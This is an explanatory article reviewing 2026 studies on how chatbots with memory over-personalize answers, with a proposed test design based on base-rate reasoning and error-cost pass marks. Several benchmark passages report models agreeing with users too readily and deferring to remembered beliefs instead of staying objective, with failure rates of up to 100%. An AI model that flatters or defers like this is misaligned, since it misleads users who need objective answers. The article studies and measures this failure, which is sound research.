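Many chatbots now store facts about a user and supply them to the model in later conversations. Some add every stored fact to each conversation, while others search for facts that resemble the new message and add only those. Either way, the model receives details that the user didn't choose to mention this time. Over-personalization means using such details when they aren't relevant to the question.

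*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give personal details too much weight, using 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. It counts three things as misuse: bringing up irrelevant facts, agreeing with the user too readily, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Some questions only seem related to what the assistant remembers. For example, a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

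Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61%. Without memory, GPT-4o mini scored nearly 100 out of 100 at avoiding irrelevant facts, because it had no facts to misuse. With a simple search of past conversations, it scored 78 on plainly unrelated questions and 59 on the deceptive ones. With MemU, a more elaborate system that organizes what it stores, it scored 38 and 37.

These scores don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use, because reviewers kept a question only if a model with memory had answered it less appropriately than the same model without memory.

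*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, giving each the user's full list of memories, about ten on average. An answer counted as a failure if a memory from one part of the user's life distorted an answer about another, or if a remembered belief made the model agree with the user when it should have been objective. The study also checked whether models used relevant memories. The table shows the failure rates of five models.

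| Model | Used an unrelated memory | Deferred to a remembered belief | Failed to use a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

The median model failed 53% of the tests for unrelated memories and about 98% of those for remembered beliefs. Both figures are high partly because a program searched for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, and because a model failed a test if even one of its three answers was bad. If the three answers are independent, a 53% failure rate could mean that only about 22% of individual answers are bad.

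A model can make good use of relevant memories without often misusing unrelated ones. Claude Opus 4.5 used almost all the relevant memories and used an unrelated one in only 18% of tests. GPT-4o also used few unrelated memories, but it missed half of the relevant ones, so it may simply have used its memories less.

### Can models tell which preferences matter?

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this question directly in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* In one of their examples, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. An assistant that remembers the preference might recommend fast tracks. In the simplest version of the test, the model sees one request and one preference, then decides whether the preference should determine the answer, contribute to it, or play no part.

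When the preference should have played no part, people recognized this 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompts told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Choosing at random among the three options would have been right 33% of the time. With several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

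Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three larger models fit this pattern, but the smallest had the lowest score. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, larger models were not reliably better or worse than smaller ones from the same family.

Newer models still give personal details too much weight. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million real, anonymized actions on social media. They count irrelevant facts, repetition, outdated preferences and socially inappropriate remarks as misuse. For instance, a hotel recommendation shouldn't mention that the user once looked into facial surgery. Claude Opus 4.8, which could search the user's files, scored 87% for restraint on general questions but 73% when the files contained a sensitive event such as a divorce or an illness.

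### Why memories intrude

Hu and colleagues give two causes. The memory systems they tested returned many entries even when nothing in the user's history was related to the question, probably because their designers wanted to avoid missing anything useful. The models then gave these entries more than twice as much attention per word as the question itself. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. Heavy attention doesn't prove that a memory caused a bad answer, since a model might need to attend to a memory to reject it.

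Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the full list of memories and still found failure rates from 4% to 91%, so poor searching can't be the whole explanation. Some irrelevant memories also do more harm than others. When the researchers paired each question with memories taken at random from other tests, failures were 2 to 12 times less common. The harmful memories tend to share a theme or a phrase with the question, as basketball does with pulled muscles.

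The form of the memory also matters, but a form that makes one model more discreet may not do the same for another. Jiang and colleagues gave two models either a user's full history or a short profile that the model had written from it. With the profile, GPT-5.5's restraint score fell slightly, from 75% to 71%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from under 60% to about 70%. In tests involving a sensitive event, Gemini revealed private information 37% of the time with the full history and 7% of the time with the profile.

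Conversational habits may explain part of the dilution effect, and they could also contribute to models giving personal details too much weight. A model trained on human writing may treat everything in its prompt as relevant, even facts that a memory system added automatically.

### How far this resembles base-rate neglect

The basketball player's question fits the comparison with base-rate neglect well. Basketball players' friends presumably recover from pulled muscles the same way anyone else's do. The memory has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for any claim about the best treatment, so it shouldn't change the answer. A model that adds advice about returning to the court has let a vivid but uninformative detail displace a good general answer, much as people ignore the base rate after reading about Dick.

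In the request for sleep audio, however, the memory works more like a base rate, because it records what this user usually wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the user's audio requests are for something with a strong rhythm, which gives prior odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that people who want something calm are 50 times as likely to ask for help falling asleep as people who want a strong rhythm. The odds that this user wants a strong rhythm are then 4 to 50, a probability of about 7%. A model that recommends fast tracks has given too much weight to what is typical of this user and too little to the request. This is the reverse of base-rate neglect, although both mistakes look like too much attention to personal details.

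Probability also can't settle every question about personalization, because many are matters of taste. A keen cook who asks how two web protocols differ should get the same facts as everyone else. But a kitchen analogy for those facts is neither true nor false, and one cook might enjoy it while another finds it tiresome. A relevant memory can also be unwelcome because it is private. The tenth mention of a hobby can annoy a user who liked the first, even though the hobby is just as relevant.

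### What users prefer

One argument for memory is that people leave out what they expect the listener to know. A vegetarian shouldn't have to say so each time they ask for a recipe. Memory can also replace a clarifying question. If an assistant's memory records that a user has two small children, it can plan a trip that includes them and state that assumption, and the user only needs to reply if the children are staying home.

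*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 judgments from 87 people to find out whether people like the results. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair was written with access to the participant's memories, and the other was written without it. The models received one of three instructions about how freely to use the memories.

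| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory to those without by 48% to 37%, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 60% to 31%.

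For each person, the researchers chose the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory had changed the answer most, so the results mainly concern heavy personalization and don't mean that memory is worthless on average. People's preferences also weren't very stable. When ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time.

Models that judged the same pairs chose the answers with memory much more often than the users did. Developers often use such judges to score answers in training. A judge that takes any mention of the user's life as a sign of quality would reward over-personalization, just as raters with a typicality bias reward familiar text. On the pairs where users had a clear preference, a scoring model trained on users' choices predicted their choice 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a judge model without such training.

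### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to give the model only memories that closely resemble the question. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, failures caused by unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model select the memories reduced failures caused by unrelated memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use relevant ones from 19% to 27%. It barely reduced deference to remembered beliefs.

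Similarity is a poor filter because it isn't the same as relevance. A question about what to take for a sore throat may have few words in common with a memory of a penicillin allergy, though the allergy could matter a great deal to the answer.

Better instructions help somewhat. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse but also suppressed useful personalization. They got a better balance from a prompt that a program had refined using models' mistakes. It instructs the model to separate directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of screening or condensing memories before the model answers. The stronger ones improved scores for avoiding over-personalization by up to 20% but often reduced performance on a test of useful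 memory, by as much as 8.5%. The gentler ones didn't reduce performance on that test, but they improved over-personalization scores by at most 6.7%.

Feng and colleagues instead have the model reason about why the user chose these words. If $i$ is what the user might want, $q$ is the request and $m$ is the set of memories, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m).$$

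The model lists several things the user might want and predicts how this user would have asked for each. It ranks the possibilities by how closely the predicted request matches the actual one, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the memories, and chooses the one with the best combined rank.

This raised the share of test cases in which the model handled every preference correctly to 24%, from 7% with the best ordinary prompt. On cases collected from a commercial assistant, the share was 73%, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. A prompt that reminded the model to check whether each memory applied reached only 13% on those cases, so simple reminders can make results worse.

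The method takes extra computation for every request, and adding ranks is a crude substitute for multiplying probabilities. In the sleep example, a strong rhythm ranks first based on the memories, and calm audio ranks first based on the request. If these are the only two possibilities, their total ranks tie and the method picks one at random, even though the odds favor calm audio by more than 12 to 1. Rough probabilities would preserve the difference between a strong hint and a weak one.

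None of these filters deals with outdated memories. Jiang and colleagues tested models on short-term interests that had ended, such as planning a cruise. GPT-5.5 still relied on the outdated interest in 26% of cases when it used a profile it had written itself, and in 51% when it used Mem0, a commercial system that searches stored facts. Storing a date with each memory, and an expected end date for plans and purchases, would help the model identify expired ones.

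Developers could also set the threshold for using a memory according to how much harm a mistake could do. A fact that could prevent serious harm is worth checking even if it seldom matters, so an assistant could check a penicillin allergy against every question about medicine and mention it only when a drug makes it relevant. A personal interest should affect an answer only when it would probably help, so the assistant could bring up the user's love of basketball only when they ask about basketball.

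## Testing a model for both errors

Most published tests mainly measure one of the two errors. Chen and colleagues' pairs of medical cases can show that a model ignores a decisive detail, but not that it overreacts to weak ones. Benchmarks for over-personalization mostly can't show when a model ignores a decisive detail. A fair test gives the same model a chance to make both errors on the same subject.

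### Four versions of each case

One way to test a model for both errors is to write every case in four versions that differ by a single sentence. The table uses the feverish user from earlier as an example.

| Version | Added sentence | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detail | None | Rest, drink plenty, see a doctor if the fever lasts | The default is wrong, or the model assumes something the user didn't say |
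| Decisive detail | "I got back from a week in Limpopo ten days ago." | Get a malaria test today | The model overlooks the detail or gives it too little weight |
| Weak detail | "I got back from a week in Cape Town ten days ago." | The default, perhaps with a question about side trips | The model overrates a striking detail |
| Irrelevant detail | "My sister bought a new car ten days ago." | The default | Almost any extra sentence can disturb the answer |

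The answers to all four versions together are more informative than any single answer. A model that recommends a malaria test every time gets the Limpopo version right without using the detail, and only the other versions reveal this. If a model answers the Limpopo and car versions well but also recommends a test for the Cape Town traveler, it distinguishes relevant details from irrelevant ones but misjudges how strong the relevant ones are.

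Some test cases should include a detail that makes the cautious answer wrong, since otherwise a model could do well just by being cautious. For example, if a user asks whether to throw away chicken that sat on the counter overnight, the default answer is yes, but the answer is no if the chicken is in an unopened can.

The test then takes five steps:

1. Write at least 100 cases. Have several experts choose the right response to each version before they see any model's answers, and drop the cases on which they disagree.
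2. Word each version in several ways, keeping the added sentences similar in length and position.
3. Give the model each version in a new conversation, several times, with the same settings and instructions that users will get.
4. Grade each answer by what it tells the user to do. An answer that mentions Cape Town but keeps the usual advice is correct.
5. Report the miss rate, which is how often the model kept the default despite a decisive detail, separately from the false override rate, which is how often it abandoned the default in the other versions.

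### Measuring the weight on the base rate and on the detail

These rates show how often a model errs, but not always why. A model that recommends a malaria test for the Cape Town traveler may be giving the trip too much weight or neglecting how rare malaria is. If the tester knows the true probabilities, a regression can distinguish between these explanations.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The tester asks the model for a probability in many cases, converts each answer to odds, and finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit

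$$\log(\text{model's odds}) = a + b \log(\text{prior odds}) + c \log(LR).$$

Here $b$ is the base-rate slope and $c$ is the detail slope. Both should be 1, and $a$ should be 0. A low $b$ means the model neglects base rates, a low $c$ means it neglects details, and a $c$ above 1 means it overreacts to details.

Suppose the prior is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 20, so the correct answer is 69%. With $a$ at 0, other slopes give different answers:

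| Base-rate slope | Detail slope | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% |

In the last row, the model makes both mistakes and still gets fairly close to the right answer. A single case can't show which slope is wrong, since an answer of 87% could equally come from a correct base-rate slope and a detail slope of about 1.4. So the tester has to vary the base rate and the likelihood ratio independently, for example by combining base rates of 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% with likelihood ratios of 1/20, 1/3, 1, 3 and 20. The log prior odds are zero at a base rate of 50%, so those cases isolate the detail slope, while cases with a likelihood ratio of 1 isolate the base-rate slope.

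This regression comes from experimental economics. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, thought the psychologists' evidence for base-rate neglect was flawed, so he designed a new experiment and restated their claim as part of a more general model. He confirmed base-rate neglect among participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but found less clear evidence among the others. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated a base-rate slope of 0.68 and a detail slope of 2.2 in another experiment. Slopes like these would raise the 69% in the worked case to more than 99%.

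A tester can measure the base-rate slope separately by changing only the stated base rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports this test on six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions, which classified German texts as written by people or AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of AI authorship by 16. In the base models, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.2 to 4, which is 6% to 51% of the correct change on the log scale. Most of the post-trained models moved too far, so a developer who assumed that assistants neglect base rates, as people do, would have corrected them in the wrong direction.

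*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) used a similar design on a larger scale. It gave a model 4,580 snapshots of patients' records, each with five different prior risks, and collected 22,900 responses. It measured the average change in predicted risk when the supplied prior rises by 10 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but its correct value depends on the case. With a likelihood ratio of 20, raising the prior from 10% to 20% should raise the answer from 69% to 83%, while raising it from 80% to 90% should add less than one point. If the prior and the answer are both converted to log-odds, the correct slope is 1 in every case.

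Correlation is also a poor substitute for the slopes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely a model's updates correlate with those that Bayes' rule implies. A model whose updates were all half the right size would still have a correlation of 1.

Answers of 0% and 100% are a problem for the regression because they have no finite log-odds. When Vitali and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how often pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control, more than 90% of the resulting likelihood ratios were infinite, compared with about 24% for people, so the researchers had to abandon a planned comparison of the ratios. Testers should get likelihood ratios from data instead of asking the model. They can also ask for answers as a number of cases in 10,000, and decide in advance how to record a 0 or a 10,000, because dropping those answers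 would hide the most extreme overreactions.

The other problem is that comparing two outcomes can't reveal every kind of neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that people may also neglect how common the detail itself is. This neglect affects both outcomes equally, so it cancels out in the comparison. To detect it, a tester would have to ask about each outcome in a separate conversation and check whether the answers add up to 100%.

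### Where the true probabilities come from

The most exact source is a random device. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) tested models on the setup from some of Grether's later experiments, in which a die or similar device picks one of two cages with known mixes of balls. The participant sees a sample and says which cage it probably came from. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior. GPT-4 usually knew that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes, and GPT-4o's choices were almost perfect.

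Such tests are now too easy to show much about how models treat ordinary messages, which rarely include the base rate or likelihood ratio. A more useful test runs the regression twice, once with those numbers in the prompt and once without them. If the slopes are right only with the numbers, the model can do the calculation but misjudges how common the condition is or how strong the detail is.

Surveys can supply true probabilities for questions that give no numbers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which records whether people have diabetes or prediabetes, along with their age, weight, blood pressure and habits. The true probability for a described person is the share of matching respondents who have the condition, and the researchers used only groups of at least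 100. A tester can also calculate the likelihood ratio of a detail such as high blood pressure from these records.

Survey figures contain errors too. If 10 of 100 respondents have a condition, the data are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%. Random errors in the base rates also tend to flatten the base-rate slope, so small groups can make a good model appear to neglect base rates. In this survey, "has diabetes" means that a doctor has told the respondent they have diabetes. A model that allowed for undiagnosed cases would give a higher figure, and the test would wrongly count that figure as an error. The question should therefore ask about diagnosed diabetes.

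Yamin and colleagues also used heart records from a New York medical center and two probability networks that a pediatrician built for fever and crying in children. The networks cover cases with no good records, but they reflect an expert's judgment, so a model's answer can differ from a network's without being wrong.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses US surveys, including one on drug use, and takes the probabilities directly from open-weight models. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 as its next word and "no" 0.03, its estimate is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. The estimate is doubtful because the other 96% of the probability goes to other words. Laubrock flagged results where the two permitted answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

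Even when the true probabilities are unknown, testers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with its own estimates, as Atwell and colleagues did. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about the world.

### Do stated probabilities match choices?

Users mostly want advice, and a model's stated probability may not reflect what determines its advice. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking the model for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, so neither answer could influence the other. They used 200 cases from each of their four sources, with five repeats.

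If a model's stated probability includes everything the model has worked out about a patient, someone who knows that probability should not predict illness any better by also knowing the model's diagnosis. In the main statistical test, the diagnosis did improve predictions for every model and every source, though often only slightly. In a separate check, adding the diagnosis reduced the average prediction error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with wide margins of uncertainty. The reduction was larger for heart disease (16% across the models) than for fever (2%).

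The stronger models' stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their advice. A tester should collect both the probabilities and the advice, in separate conversations. If a model's stated probability for a condition is 17% and it advises against a check that is worthwhile above 10%, its estimate may be fine but its threshold wrong, which more training on base rates would not fix.

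### Wording and sample size

Small changes in wording can affect an answer as much as the detail being tested. In Laubrock's study, one base model labeled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written when the prompt named the two options in one order, and 0% when the order was reversed. Yamin and colleagues told models that their answers would be scored by squared error, which should not change an honest estimate. Llama 4 Scout's answers typically shifted by 22 percentage points, about twice as much as when the researchers repeated a question. GPT-5's answers at its high reasoning setting shifted no more than they did when a question was repeated.

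Tests that change a problem's details can give misleading results, as a dispute over mathematics problems shows. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 grade-school problems and makes 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

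The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which the original study had not recognized as a problem. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the change was no longer significant with any of four reworded prompts. These five models may have relied on the familiar format of the original prompt, or they may just be very sensitive to wording.

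The retest doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance with only 100 original problems. It also covered only older open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. But its criticisms apply to any test of this type. In the four-version test, if the decisive details were always longer than the weak ones, or always included a place name, a model might seem to recognize decisive details when it was reacting only to the length or the place name.

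To calculate the uncertainty in the retest, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole problems, because answers to versions of the same problem are not independent. For the four-version test, one would draw cases at random with replacement, keep all the versions and repeats of each case together, and recalculate the error rates. After about 2,000 rounds of this, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of uncertainty.

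Repeating a question is a poor substitute for writing more cases. Suppose a tester has 200 cases and asks a model about each one five times, and the correlation between answers to the same case is 0.8. The 1,000 answers then contain about as much information as 238 independent ones.

### The mix of cases and the pass mark

Suppose a model catches 90% of exceptions, meaning cases where a detail makes the default answer wrong, and wrongly overrides the default in 5% of ordinary cases. It scores 92.5% on a test where half the cases are exceptions. Its usefulness in practice depends on how common exceptions are among real cases.

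| Share of exceptions | Model's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors if it never overrides | Share of its overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 55 | 100 | 67% |
| 2% | 51 | 20 | 27% |

When exceptions are 2% of cases, the model errs 5.1% of the time, while a model that always gave the default answer would err 2% of the time. With 49 ordinary cases for every exception, the model wrongly overrides the default more often than it correctly catches an exception, even though its error rate on each kind of case is no higher than it was on the test.

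A test can still include many more exceptions than real use does. With a realistic mix, a tester would need about 5,000 cases to get 100 exceptions. It takes less work to measure the miss rate and false override rate on a balanced test, estimate the share of exceptions from a sample of real messages, and combine the three figures.

The costs of the errors determine the pass mark. Let $e$ be the share of exceptions in real use, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false override rate. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false override. The average cost per case is $emM + (1-e)fF$, compared with $eM$ for a model that never overrides. The tested model is better if

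$$\frac{1-m}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{F}{M}.$$

This is the break-even condition for overriding a statistical rule, applied to all the model's overrides together. In the example, the left side is 0.90/0.05, or 18. With 2% exceptions and equal costs, the right side is 49, so the model fails. To pass with the same miss rate, it would need a false override rate below about 1.8%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false override, the right side falls to 4.9 and the model passes.

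When misses are very harmful, beating a model that never overrides the typical-case default is too low a standard. A developer should also compare the new model's average harm from its errors with that of the current model and of a simple rule, such as recommending a malaria test to everyone with a fever who mentions a country with malaria.

The model should meet the pass mark even after allowing for uncertainty in its error rates. If a model makes no false overrides in 100 independent cases, its true false-override rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1.8% would take about 165 cases with no false overrides.

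Errors of the same type can also differ in how much harm they do. Mu and colleagues account for such differences by scoring a participant's expected chance of picking the correct cage, as a share of the best possible chance. Picking the less likely cage lowers the chance of being correct by 10 percentage points when the probabilities are 55% and 45%, but by 90 points when they are 95% and 5%. Two models that agree with Bayes' rule equally often can therefore get different scores. For a chatbot, the tester can rate the harm an error would do in each case and add up the ratings for the errors it makes. A rare disaster may barely change the average, so a detail that could save a life, such as the week in Limpopo, needs its own limit on misses.
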